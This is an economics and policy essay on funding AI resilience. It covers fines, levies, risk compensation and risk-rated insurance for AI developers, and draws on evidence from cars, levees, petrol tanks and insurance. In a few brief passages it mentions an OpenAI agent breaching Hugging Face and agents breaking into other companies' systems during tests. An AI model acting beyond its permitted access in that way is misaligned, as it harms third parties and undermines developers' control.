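### The size of today's fines

Legal penalties could compensate if a payment did weaken conscience or public pressure, but only if they were large enough. New York's RAISE Act will allow a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover on providers of general-purpose models. The table shows both limits for developers of different sizes, starting at the RAISE Act's revenue threshold for large developers.

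| Developer's annual revenue | New York's maximum for a first violation, as a share of revenue | EU maximum at 3% of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | $15 million |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | $150 million |
| $20 billion | 0.005% | $600 million |

A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Suppose the developer in the running example has this revenue, and a disaster would always bring the maximum fine on top of the $250 million it expects to lose. New York's fine would lead it to spend about $10,000 more on care, which would reduce expected harm by about $40,000 from $20 million. The European fine would lead it to raise its spending on care from $4 million to $8.2 million, which would reduce expected harm to about $10.8 million.

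Suppose a levy removed the extra motive in the earlier example, which was equivalent to a loss of $110 million. New York's maximum fine would replace less than a hundredth of that motive, while the European maximum would more than replace it. Both comparisons overstate the fines' effect, because regulators may impose less than the maximum and they punish broken rules rather than harm. A developer that complied with every rule might owe no fine after a disaster.

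Even so, a small fine may influence firms more than its share of revenue suggests. Shimshack and Ward estimate that increasing a fine by 1% reduced violations by only about 0.11%, so the mills may have cared more about whether a regulator imposed a fine than about its size. A first fine in New York could bring bad publicity and lead developers to expect stricter treatment later. But if developers came to see $1 million as the worst that could happen, the fine might reassure them instead, as may have happened with the parents in Haifa.

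### How to test developers directly

No government has yet imposed a resilience levy on AI developers, so no one has been able to measure how they respond to one. If a levy applied to only some developers, researchers could compare how risk-taking changed among those that paid and those that did not, as in the studies of bank levies. They would need records from before the levy began.

Suppose developers subject to the levy cut their testing from 60 days per release to 48, while other developers cut theirs from 50 days to 45. Competition affects both groups, so it might explain five days of the cut. The remaining seven days would be the estimated effect of the levy. The estimate would be more convincing if testing times in the two groups had changed by similar amounts for several years before the levy.

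Spending on safety is an unreliable measure of a developer's caution, because the developer could describe ordinary engineering as safety work or spend less when testing becomes cheaper. Researchers should also record how often a failed test led the company to delay, change or cancel a release. An outside laboratory could run the same tests for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards on every released model, without knowing which companies paid the levy. Researchers should count releases separately, because a charge per release could lead a company to launch fewer models without changing the care it takes with each.

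The small number of developers is the hardest problem. Suppose three developers pay the levy and four do not. There are 35 ways to choose three companies from seven, so if the levy had no effect and a lottery decided who paid, the payers would still show the largest average fall in care by chance about once in 35 times. With two payers and three others, this would happen once in ten times, so even a dramatic fall would be weak evidence. Studying many releases from each company would make the measurements more precise, but the comparison would still be limited by the number of companies.

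A revenue threshold is also much less informative than a lottery, because large companies differ from small ones in many ways. A government could instead phase in the levy over three years, drawing lots to decide when each developer starts paying. The lottery might be acceptable because all developers would eventually pay. The levy should start at a different time from any new safety rules, so that researchers can separate their effects. Developers not yet paying might still copy paying rivals that rushed their releases, in which case the comparison would understate the harm.

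Researchers could study the psychological part of the question without waiting for a levy, by asking staff at several AI companies whether a fictional model with worrying test results is ready for release. A randomly chosen half would first read about their employer's real contributions to resilience. If licensing occurs, that half should approve the release more often. Detecting a rise in approval from 50% to 60% with reasonable confidence would take about 390 people in each half. Because licensing may depend on whether others are watching, some participants should answer anonymously and others in front of colleagues, which would require a larger sample. Although the release would be imaginary, the study would test the people whose restraint a levy might weaken.

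## When better defences make risk seem acceptable

A resilience fund could also reduce caution if it works. Once hospitals have air filters and water utilities have patched their software, a dangerous model can do less damage. The developer may then decide that the model needs less testing, and a regulator may allow a release that it would otherwise have blocked. This could happen even if nobody felt less obliged to be careful and the fund reimbursed none of the developer's losses.

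People who are better protected take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. This effect depends on the defences, regardless of who paid for them. If taxpayers had bought the air filters, the developer would have the same reason to test less.

### Defences that halve every harm

Suppose that the fund's defences halve the damage from any disaster in the running example, from $1 billion to $500 million. The developer still expects to pay for a quarter of it, which is now $125 million. In millions of dollars, it chooses care, e, to minimise

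12.5/(1 + e) + e.

The minimum is at (1 + e)² = 12.5, so the developer spends about $2.5 million on care instead of $4 million, and the chance of disaster rises from 2% to about 2.8%. Expected harm falls from $20 million to about $14 million. It would have fallen to $10 million if the developer had stayed as careful as before.

The table leaves out the cost of the defences. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

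| Situation | Care | Expected harm | Expected harm plus care |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defences, developer's choice | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| No defences, best level of care | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Defences, care unchanged | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Defences, developer's choice | 2.5 | 14.1 | 16.7 |
| Defences, best level of care | 6.1 | 7.1 | 13.1 |

People are safer even though the developer is less careful. The defences prevent $10 million of expected harm and the developer's response adds back only about $4 million, so the formula for the licensing effect gives about −$6 million. To halve expected harm after that response, the defences would have to cut the damage by three quarters.

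Some reduction in care is efficient, because each dollar of care now prevents half as much harm. The best level of spending on care falls from $9 million to about $6.1 million. A developer that bore all the harm would make this cut, which saves $2.9 million and adds $2.1 million of expected harm. But the developer that bears a quarter of the harm was already spending less than $6.1 million. Its cut saves about $1.5 million and adds about $4.1 million of expected harm, most of which falls on other people.

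The defences also make each release cheaper for the developer, cutting the combined cost of care and expected damages from $9 million to about $6.1 million. Some releases that were not worthwhile before therefore become so. If the developer made 15 releases a year instead of ten, expected harm would rise from $200 million a year to about $212 million. Any increase in releases of more than about 41% would leave expected harm higher than it was without the defences. A levy of about $3 million per release would cancel the developer's saving.

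A regulator's response could matter as much as the developer's. Suppose the law forbids any release with expected harm above $10 million. To comply, the developer has to spend $9 million on care without the defences, but only $4 million with them. Expected harm is $10 million in both cases, so the developer saves $5 million and the public is no safer. If the regulator instead kept requiring $9 million of care, expected harm would fall to $5 million. Harm and care add up to $14 million under either rule, so the choice of rule determines whether the developer or the public benefits from the defences.

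### Drivers in safer cars

The best-known evidence of risk compensation concerns the car safety rules that the United States imposed in the 1960s. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman argued that the rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. In another 1975 study, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), he concluded that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate". According to *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977), Peltzman believed that more deaths outside cars had offset the fall in deaths inside them, which would mean that the rules had moved some of the danger from drivers to pedestrians.

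Drivers want to arrive quickly as well as safely, and an airbag reduces the risk of injury at any given speed. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, show that a driver can take the benefit as extra safety, extra speed or both. In theory, a driver could even end up less safe than before, so the size of the response has to be measured.

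Most later studies found a smaller response than Peltzman did. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that safety devices led to some extra risk-taking but prevented far more harm than it caused. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with more data and found little or no offsetting. Peltzman later said in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the effect.

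Studies of seat-belt laws support the same conclusion. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated, and found no significant sign of more dangerous driving. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019 and found that laws letting the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside vehicles by 5% to 9%. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise in the main comparisons, but they did in some alternative calculations, including several that gave more weight to populous states, so a small effect remains possible.

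The strongest later support for Peltzman comes from Winston and colleagues' data on 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996. In that time, 271 of the drivers changed to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers took this as a sign that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster. But they did not observe anyone's speed, and only 16 accidents in the sample caused evident injury or worse. Engineers expected early airbags to prevent about a fifth of injuries, and a benefit of that size would be easy to miss with so few cases.

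Maheshri and Winston (2026) explain in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* why the dispute has lasted so long. Crash tests don't capture how drivers react to being safer, and police reports omit everyone who avoided a crash. They consider comparisons between whole states more credible, though these can answer fewer questions. The seat-belt studies make this kind of comparison, which is a reason to trust their finding that drivers offset little of the benefit.

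Racing drivers seem to respond more to safety measures than ordinary drivers do. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, in which compulsory head-and-neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers while accidents per race increased. In Formula One, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safety improvements between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Speed is worth more to a racing driver than to a commuter, and AI developers that compete to release first may be more like the racing driver. But a racing driver can feel the restraint, while a developer would notice a stockpile of respirators only if someone at the company revised an estimate of the damage its models could do.

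### Building behind levees

Levees, the embankments that hold back rivers, resemble resilience spending more closely. The public usually pays for them, and they can change both how much people build on a floodplain and how carefully they prepare for floods. *Sociohydrology* traces this concern to Gilbert White, who in the 1940s criticised America's heavy reliance on flood barriers.

*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) found that new levees increased the rate of house building by more than 50% compared with areas without them. An increase of that size in the developer's releases would use up the gain in the running example. *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used a national database of levees and decades of maps, and found that urban growth on protected land accelerated by 62% after a levee went up, against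 29% in the county as a whole. The levees may not have caused the entire difference, since towns that expect to grow have more reason to build them. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, the same researchers show that growth slowed after construction in some counties, and they acknowledge that they measured building rather than flood risk.

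The pattern weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s. Ding and colleagues attribute this to laws that restrained building on floodplains. If they are right, a government can keep most of the benefit of a defence by limiting what people do behind it. The equivalent for AI would be to keep release standards in place as defences improve.

Levees also show the danger of a defence that stops ordinary disasters but not extreme ones. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) describes Char Jabbar, a village in Bangladesh that got new levees in 1964. Many people moved there. In November 1970 a cyclone sent water over the levees and about 6,000 people died. Better software security could have a similar weakness if it stopped the routine attacks that keep people careful, but not the rare attack that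 shuts down a power grid.

Ferdous and colleagues also compared areas along the Jamuna River, which has had a levee on only one bank since the 1960s. Population density grew by 22 people per square kilometre a year in one protected district and by 10 in an unprotected district across the river. In the 2017 flood, three people per 100,000 died in the protected rural area and one per 100,000 in the unprotected one. Two people per 100,000 died in the better-protected of two towns and one per 100,000 in the other. But given the populations, these rates represent only about nine deaths in all, and Ferdous and colleagues advise caution. The protected areas also suffered less damage in ordinary years and grew richer, so the levees may still have been worth building.

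### Does talk of adaptation weaken support for prevention?

Climate researchers have had a similar worry about adaptation, which means preparing for a hotter world with measures such as sea walls and drought-resistant farming. People who hear about adaptation might feel less need to cut emissions. Hearing about it might instead remind them how serious the danger is and increase their support for cuts.

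Experiments have mostly found no drop in support for cutting emissions when people learn about adaptation. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) found no evidence that discussing adaptation made people less concerned about climate change or less willing to support emission cuts. In their first experiment, political moderates who read about adaptation gave climate change a higher priority, but the second experiment did not reproduce this.

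Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers, whose own work causes emissions. Some of the farmers watched a video about cover crops, which protect the soil alongside or after the main crop. Those who saw the crops presented as a way to adapt to climate change were more supportive of national emission cuts than farmers who saw no video. Presenting the same crops as a way to reduce emissions had no significant effect. Neither video changed how many farmers applied for a subsidy to plant them. Byfuglien and colleagues also describe five experiments that Urban and colleagues ran in four countries. Two of the experiments found that thinking about adaptation first made people more favourable to cutting emissions.

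Some remedies may be more reassuring than others. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found in 2017 that learning about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air can reduce support for emission cuts. This may be because removal seems to solve the problem, while a sea wall only makes it easier to live with. Similarly, buying respirators because of AI might alarm a government's voters, while promising that AI would catch every cyberattack might calm them. These experiments are better evidence about public pressure on developers than about developers themselves, since few of the participants had much to gain from taking more risk.

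### The case for resilience spending

Supporters of resilience spending argue that making AI models safer will not be enough. Zaremba compares AI with electricity, which caused fires and electrocutions after Edison's power station began lighting Manhattan in 1882. Some cities debated giving it up. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and a national electrical code eventually made it safe enough for a child to use a light switch. That took decades, and he expects that we will have only years to do the same for AI. Zaremba still calls model safety critical. His comparison supports that too, because many of the measures he lists made the wiring itself safer, just as a developer's own precautions make a model safer.

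Anthropic argues that defences against biological and cyber attacks work "wherever the capability originates". A respirator protects its wearer equally from a natural virus and one designed with a stolen model. Stockpiles and surveillance systems take years to build, so a government that waits for a crisis will be too late.

Anthropic concedes in its framework that plans for resilience are less developed for loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's control. This matters for the running example because the same precautions may guard against several dangers. Suppose half the expected harm comes from attacks, which the defences halve, and half from loss of control, which they don't affect. The developer would cut care from $4 million to about $3.3 million. Total expected harm would still fall, from $20 million to about $17.3 million, but the part from loss of control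 would rise from $10 million to about $11.5 million.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest argument that controlling AI models will become harder. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3. As costs fall, a government would have to supervise ever smaller developers, some of them in countries with looser rules. Thieves can also steal models, and people who can download a model can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

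Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while "holding fixed" which capabilities exist and how they spread. This is a sensible way to measure what a defence does, but it rules out risk compensation by assumption. Elsewhere they expect adaptation to change how AI spreads, and they welcome that change. A society with better defences could let scientists use models that know more virology, or let developers publish models for anyone to download, with less danger than it would otherwise face. The increase in activity that worries critics is therefore partly what supporters want. The increase is worthwhile if the extra releases do more good than harm, but a developer that pays for only a quarter of the harm is badly placed to judge whether they do.

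### Whether resilience excuses haste

Critics accuse developers of using grants to delay reform. Tech Policy Press' *Beware of OpenAI's Grantwashing on AI Harms* argues that policymakers see what looks like responsible self-regulation and stop calling for change, while companies release products to hundreds of millions of people faster than researchers can study their safety. The article doesn't object to companies paying for research, and suggests that AI companies could commit a share similar to the 3% to 5% of the Human Genome Project's annual research budget that its leaders set aside for independent work on ethical, legal and social questions.

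A developer could reply that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever it does. If it holds back a model that can find security flaws, a rival may release an equally capable one within a year, and the water utility will need better software either way. This is a good argument for building the defences, whoever pays for them, but a weaker one for releasing the model sooner. If the defences take three years to build and the rival's model arrives in one, releasing now would expose the utility to three years of danger instead of two.

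Waiting also has a drawback, because the utility could use the same model to find and fix its own flaws. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer makes a system available gradually so that society has time to adapt. Defenders could then get access before attackers. The argument about rivals also has little bearing on harm that a developer's systems cause on their own. When OpenAI's agent breached Hugging Face, the precautions that mattered were OpenAI's, and a rival's progress would not have made them less useful.

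## Charging each developer according to its risk

Compensation pools and good defences can both weaken a developer's reasons for taking care, and a flat levy does not replace them. A risk-rated contribution might, because the developer would pay less as its releases became safer and so receive part of the benefit of preventing harm.

### The saving matters more than the bill

Take the running example without any pool or defences. The developer expects to pay for a quarter of any harm and spends $4 million on care. Suppose a fund now also charges it 39% of the expected harm from each release. Every dollar of expected harm it prevents then saves it 64 cents, 25 in damages and 39 in contributions. In millions of dollars, it chooses care, e, to minimise

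64/(1 + e) + e.

The minimum is at (1 + e)² = 64, so the developer spends $7 million on care, and expected harm falls from $20 million to $12.5 million.

The contribution needed to achieve this is fairly small. At its old level of care, the developer would owe $7.8 million per release, about half the $15 million flat levy that left its care unchanged. If it spends another $3 million on care, its contribution falls by about $2.9 million and its expected damages by about $1.9 million. A government could refund every developer the same sum per release without weakening the incentive to take care, although the refund would make extra releases cheaper.

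In general, if a share s of each change in expected harm reaches the developer, by whatever route, it chooses care so that

1 + e = 10√s.

The table applies this to several arrangements, in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Share reaching the developer | Care | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for a quarter, with or without a flat levy | 25% | 4 | 20 |
| The same liability plus a 39% rating | 64% | 7 | 12.5 |
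| The same liability plus a 75% rating | 100% | 9 | 10 |
| A 16% rating instead of liability | 16% | 3 | 25 |

The last row shows how a contribution can depend on safety and still license greater risk-taking. If the law excuses the developer from liability in return for a contribution that reflects only 16% of each change in expected harm, the developer cuts its spending on care to $3 million, and expected harm rises by $5 million per release. The developer's cost per release also falls from $9 million in care and damages to $7 million in care and contributions, so it will probably make more releases. A contribution that replaces this developer's liability has to reflect at least 25% of each change in expected harm to keep care where it was.

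A risk-rated contribution could weaken conscience, as the Haifa fine may have done, so the same comparison applies here. In the earlier example, conscience and reputation raised spending on care from $4 million to $5 million. A 39% rating would more than make up for losing them, but with a 5% rating, spending would fall to about $4.5 million.

### Petrol tanks in Michigan

The best test of risk-rating among the cases here concerns leaking petrol tanks. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required American petrol stations to show that they could pay to clean up leaks from their underground tanks. To help them, Michigan, Illinois and Indiana created state funds that paid for the clean-up and for damage to neighbours. A station typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new and double-walled or old and bare steel, and a tax on petrol supplied most of the money.

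By the mid-1990s, claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its petrol tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 its stations had to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared the two states after the change, using records of about 236,000 tanks.

Private insurers charged according to a tank's age, material, construction and history of leaks. One large insurer's basic price ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. A station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, which was more than the cost of doing so, estimated by Yin and colleagues at about $2,700. Under a state fund, the station would have borne the same cost and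 saved nothing on its fee.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.5 | 2.6 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.2 | 2.8 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.6 | 1.8 | 49% |

Leaks became less common everywhere, partly because federal rules required better tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's did, a difference of nearly a quarter of Michigan's original rate. Over eight years, this meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks, each of which would have cost about $125,000 to clean up.

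About half of the extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, which cut their number of tanks by 16% while similar stations in Illinois and Indiana hardly changed theirs. The other half came from stations that closed. The ones Michigan lost had leaked more, though it lost no larger a share of its stations than Illinois did. A risk-rated contribution could likewise work partly by making the most dangerous AI developers leave the business, which a flat levy would do only by chance.

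Only Michigan changed its system, so something else about the state might explain part of the result. Its stations started with more old tanks, which gave them more room to improve. But catching up is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Michigan's leak rate was above that of Illinois until 1995 and below it in most years afterwards. Stations might also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, since a past leak raised them by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues doubt this, because a station that failed to report a suspected leak risked a penalty of $11,000 a day, and inspectors checked the ground whenever a tank was removed.

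The comparison is between two ways of covering stations' losses, so it shows that risk-rating can undo some of the moral hazard that coverage creates, but not that risk-rating improves on ordinary liability. Michigan also changed more than the price. Private policies left the station to pay the first $5,000 or $10,000 of a claim, and some insurers refused to cover the worst tanks.

The state funds could also encourage care by withholding payment from stations that broke the technical rules. William Foskett, an official at the federal environmental agency, told the researchers that funds did not necessarily use this power, because cleaning up the site mattered more than punishing its owner. A resilience fund would face the same difficulty, since it could hardly leave a hospital undefended to punish a developer. It would have to encourage care through what it charges developers.

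Charging in advance also collects money from firms that could not pay a penalty later. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that fines after a leak do too little to deter small fuel stations, because small firms often have too few assets to pay them. A premium is due before any leak, while the firm still has money.

### Ratings that hardly vary

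A nominally risk-rated contribution can reward very little care, as happened with American deposit insurance. Every bank paid the same rate until 1993, when riskier banks began to pay more. But from 1996 the law let sound, well-capitalised banks pay nothing as long as the insurance fund was full, and for about ten years more than nine in ten banks did so. Those banks had a reason to stay in the top group, but none of them could lower its premium by becoming safer.

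The European Union's fund for failing banks multiplies a bank's basic contribution by a figure between 0.8 and 1.5, depending on its risk. The riskiest bank therefore pays less than twice as much as the safest bank of the same size. If an AI fund used this range with a basic contribution of $10 million per release, a developer that moved from the worst rating to the best would save $7 million per release. In the running example, spending $9 million on care instead of nothing prevents $90 million of expected harm, so the developer's saving would equal only about 8% of the harm prevented. The European fund also stopped collecting regular contributions in 2024 because it had reached its target. If a resilience fund did the same, developers would no longer save on contributions by taking more care, even if the danger were growing.

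Workers' compensation insurance in America has a different limit. A large employer's premium depends heavily on its own workers' injuries, but a small workshop mostly pays the average for its trade, because an insurer can tell little about how careful it is from one accident or none. AI developers are large companies, but for catastrophes they resemble the small workshop, because none has a long record of them for an insurer to examine.

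### Asking experts to set the price

If fees cannot be based on past losses, they might be based on informed opinion. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government promise to pay for disasters AI developers cause (indemnify them) and charge them a compulsory fee that reflects the risk. The scheme would apply to anyone training a model above a threshold of "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

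A government agency would first list possible disasters and put a value on the harm each would do. It would then survey experts, including the developers, on how likely each disaster is. The scale of fees would be based on these likelihoods and values, and would stay fixed until the next survey, perhaps a year later. A developer would pay each time it trained a large model, and could train one only if it had taken part in the latest survey.

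Charging by risk is attractive mainly because a fee can reflect disasters too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. If a developer's models had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing another $16 trillion pandemic, the expected harm would be $1.6 billion a year, a fee the largest companies could pay. Trout extends this argument to disasters that might end humanity. Nobody could be compensated after that, but the fee would already have given the developer a reason to reduce the risk.

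Fees under the American indemnity for nuclear plants depended on a plant's maximum power, so operators could lower them only by choosing a smaller plant. Trout wants to avoid this weakness, but the AI proposal comes close to repeating it. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, and the sample survey question is about how likely a model trained with a given amount is to cause a disaster. If the experts estimated only that, a careful and a careless developer training models with the same effective compute would pay the same fee.

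The industry could still lower its fees by becoming safer, but each developer would receive only a fraction of the saving from its own improvements. With five similar developers, one that halved its own risk would reduce the average by only a tenth. Trout does mention individual fees, but these would reward care only if the experts judged each developer separately and knew a good deal about its precautions.

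Trout would spend the money partly on safety research, through quadratic financing. Developers contribute to the projects they want, and the government tops up each project until its total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the total in millions would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16, of which the government would pay $12 million. One developer giving $4 million would attract no top-up. This favours research that helps several developers, which each might otherwise leave the others to fund. Such research would reduce danger at its source, whereas a resilience fund would spend the money on defences elsewhere.

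### The Bayesian Truth Serum

The experts need a reason to answer honestly, and nobody can check their estimates against disasters that may never happen. Trout's solution is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts how the other respondents will answer. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The main part of the score for an answer is

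ln(share who gave the answer ÷ share whom respondents predicted would give it),

where ln is the natural logarithm, which is positive when the actual share is larger than the predicted one and negative when it is smaller. If predictions differ, the formula uses a type of average called the geometric mean. Respondents also earn something for predicting accurately.

Suppose 100 experts say whether a developer's next model has more than a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. They all predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Each "yes" earns ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41 points. Each "no" earns ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than predicted, and the majority gets no points for its size.

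Experts do best by answering honestly because their own opinions are evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen a worrying test result will suspect that others have seen similar results, and that people who haven't seen them underestimate how many respondents are worried. The expert therefore expects "yes", the answer they believe, to be surprisingly common. An expert who has seen only reassuring evidence can reason the same way towards "no".

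This works only if each respondent expects most of the others to be honest. Trout therefore proposes heavy fines for collusion, rewards for whistleblowers, and a survey in which independent experts greatly outnumber developers. Developers also could not run their own survey just before the official one, because respondents must base their predictions on what they privately know, not on earlier results.

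A developer also has a reason to understate its own risk, though the incentive is small when the panel is large. Suppose the developer in the running example pays 39% of the average estimate from 100 respondents, and reports an expected harm of $10 million when it believes the figure is $20 million. The average falls by $100,000 and the developer saves $39,000 per release. A larger reward for honesty would keep it truthful. With a panel of ten, the reward would have to exceed $390,000.

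Trout's other option is to ignore a developer's estimate when setting that developer's fee. The developer could then lower its fee only if its rivals agreed to understate its risk, and each rival would gain by refusing, because a higher fee hurts a competitor. But a rival might also exaggerate the risk, so the reward for honesty would still have to be large enough to prevent that.

A harder problem is that the method rewards sincerity rather than knowledge. Independent experts who cannot see inside two companies may sincerely give a careful developer and a careless one the same estimate, in which case the fee will not reward care. Developers' staff know more, but they have to be a small minority of the panel so that everyone can expect honesty. Trout hopes that developers will use the survey to reveal what their private information implies about risk without giving away secrets. But a few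 well-informed answers among a hundred would hardly change the average. Trout reports that the available studies of the method agree with the theory, but wants more tests.

### When insurers make their customers more careful

Private insurers have experience pricing risk, but whether they reduce it has long been disputed. Insurance creates moral hazard, but it also gives insurers reasons to inspect their customers, charge careless ones more and refuse the worst. Trout's 2025 article uses the term "net regulatory effect" for cases where these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

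Suppose the law made the developer in the running example insure against the whole $1 billion loss, with no deductible. The insurer would have to make the premium reflect more than a quarter of any change in expected harm, or the insurance would make the developer less careful. If the developer had to pay the first $90 million itself, the premium would need to reflect only a little more than 16% of any change.

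According to Trout, insurers try hardest when they have a few large customers and a single disaster could ruin them. People in the industry report that policies above about $100 million get much more attention than smaller ones. An insurer can set a rough price for frequent, minor losses and correct it as claims come in, but it cannot do that for a catastrophe. The pollution studies Trout cites fit this pattern. Insurance against frequent minor pollution sometimes made firms less careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

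Competition can weaken insurers' efforts to make developers safer. If an insurer pays to make a developer safer, a rival that didn't pay for the improvement may win the developer over with a lower premium. New insurers may also charge too little to win customers and collect data. A single specialised insurer keeps more of the benefit of its safety work. Trout cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly spend more on preventing losses.

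Insurers can also save money by reducing lawsuits instead of accidents. Some cyber insurers have done this by hiring lawyers who keep damaging findings about a breach confidential. Trout therefore prefers clear and strict liability, because it gives insurers less to gain from legal manoeuvres and makes preventing harm the better investment.

Trout recommends requiring insurance only for the catastrophic risks of a few major developers. The rule would exclude insurers wholly owned by the developer they insure, because the developer would be paying premiums to itself. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, stands to gain if developers need more insurance, although it did not fund the research. The article does more than promote insurance, since it describes many cases in which insurers failed to reduce harm. But it relies largely on theory and case studies, so it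 is better evidence of when insurance could help than of how much it would help.

Trout is much less hopeful about national compensation funds that charge a flat tax, such as the American oil spill fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed charge per barrel. Trout expects such funds to create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance and thinks they make sense only alongside strict regulation.

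Insurance also suits some AI dangers better than others. Trout finds that insurers have much more trouble reducing losses from deliberate crime than from accidents, because criminals change their methods and may even seek out insured victims. An AI agent that breaks into other companies' systems during a test is an accident on the developer's part, but a terrorist who uses a model to design a virus intends the harm, and the developer's insurer has no control over the terrorist.

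### Mutuals and catastrophe bonds

A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. American nuclear operators formed one after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and its premiums depend partly on inspections by the industry's safety body. Members help pay for one another's disasters, so each has a reason to watch the others, and engineers from the same industry may notice dangers that an ordinary insurer would miss.

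Sharing losses also reduces what a careless member pays for its own disasters. If five equal developers formed a mutual that covered all losses, each would bear a fifth of a $1 billion loss, less than the quarter that the developer in the running example already expects to bear. Without inspections or risk-rated premiums, that developer's spending on care would fall from $4 million to about $3.5 million, and expected harm would rise to about $22.4 million. Rival AI companies might also be reluctant to show each other how their models work, which would make inspections harder than at nuclear plants.

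Investors set the price of a catastrophe bond. They lend money for a fixed period, often three years, and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. If they think the chance is 2% a year, they will want at least 2% a year in extra interest. A developer that had to issue such a bond against disasters involving its own models would pay less interest if it could convince investors that the models were safe. But the interest rate would usually stay fixed until the next bond, so taking more care would not lower it before then. If the bond covered AI disasters in general, a single developer's care would affect the rate even less, because investors would set one price for the whole industry.

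### Whether anyone can measure the risk

A rating rewards care only if it falls when the danger does, but it does not have to be accurate. If an assessor's estimates are randomly $5 million too high or too low, a developer still expects to save as much by becoming safer as it would if they were accurate. It is easier to make the rating track the danger for a petrol tank, whose age and material anyone can check, than for an AI model.

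Past losses are of little help in judging a developer's risk. Suppose one developer's releases each have a 2% chance of disaster and another's have a 4% chance. After ten releases, the safer developer has an 82% chance of a clean record and the more dangerous one has a 66% chance, so an insurer can learn very little from a clean record about which developer it is dealing with. Even 100 releases would leave room for doubt, and by then both companies would be selling quite different models from the ones they started with.

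The speed of change makes pricing harder. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so last year's claims come from systems much less capable than the ones an insurer has to price. Losses may also occur together, because three companies' models are behind more than 80% of deployments and a fault in one of those models could produce thousands of claims at once.

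Trout and colleagues, who include people from insurers and AI companies, suggest using scores on performance tests in place of missing claims data. They believe businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers pool their data and agree on standards. But they expect the most extreme risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control, to need special arrangements, including a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and government support. Resilience funds exist mainly to address such risks.

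Trout's earlier review of insurers' track records supports the same conclusion. Insurers have priced nuclear accidents fairly well because they knew what kind of event to expect, even though it was rare. But they did not foresee the terrorist attacks of 2001 or the long business closures of the coronavirus pandemic. An assessor might therefore be able to price the risk of a familiar type of cyberattack but miss a danger that no one has yet thought to test for.

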